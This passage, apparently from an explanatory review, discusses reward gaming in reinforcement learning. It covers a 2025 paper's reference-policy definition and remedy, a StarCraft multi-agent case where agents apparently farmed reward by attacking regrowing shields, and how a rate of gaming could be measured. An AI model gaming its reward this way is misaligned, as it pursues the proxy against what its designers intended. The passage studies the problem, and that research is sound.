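*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2025) builds on the earlier definition and experiments. It defines reward gaming relative to a reference policy, such as one that already does the task reasonably well. The proxy and the true reward are correlated in the situations this policy encounters, but optimising the proxy produces a policy that does worse than the reference policy on the true reward. MA-Trace's results show a similar pattern. While the team was learning to fight, more damage went with more wins, but later the return kept rising as the win rate fell.

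The proposed remedy penalises the new policy for visiting states and taking actions at very different rates from a reference policy. This could discourage a StarCraft team from spending most of a battle waiting for shields to recover. But a team that has never earned a goal-only reward has no competent policy to use as a reference, so it would first need another source of good behaviour, such as demonstrations.

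### How often it happens

The case reports show that reward gaming can happen, but not how often, because researchers have more reason to write about a reward that was gamed than about one that worked. Most of the detailed cases also involve a single agent, so they do not show whether teammates make gaming more or less likely. A loophole that requires several agents to act together could be harder to find, but a shared reward could let the whole team benefit from one agent's exploit.

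The MA-Trace paper reports results for a whole set of battles, and its method mastered every task except one, where it apparently kept attacking enemies' regrowing shields to collect more reward. This doesn't give a general rate of unintended behaviour, because it covers one algorithm with one family of rewards, and the loophole depends on shields that regrow. Pan and colleagues' results don't give one either, since they deliberately chose faulty rewards. To estimate a rate for teams, researchers would need to sample rewards that designers actually use, train several teams with each, and measure performance on the intended task separately from the reward.
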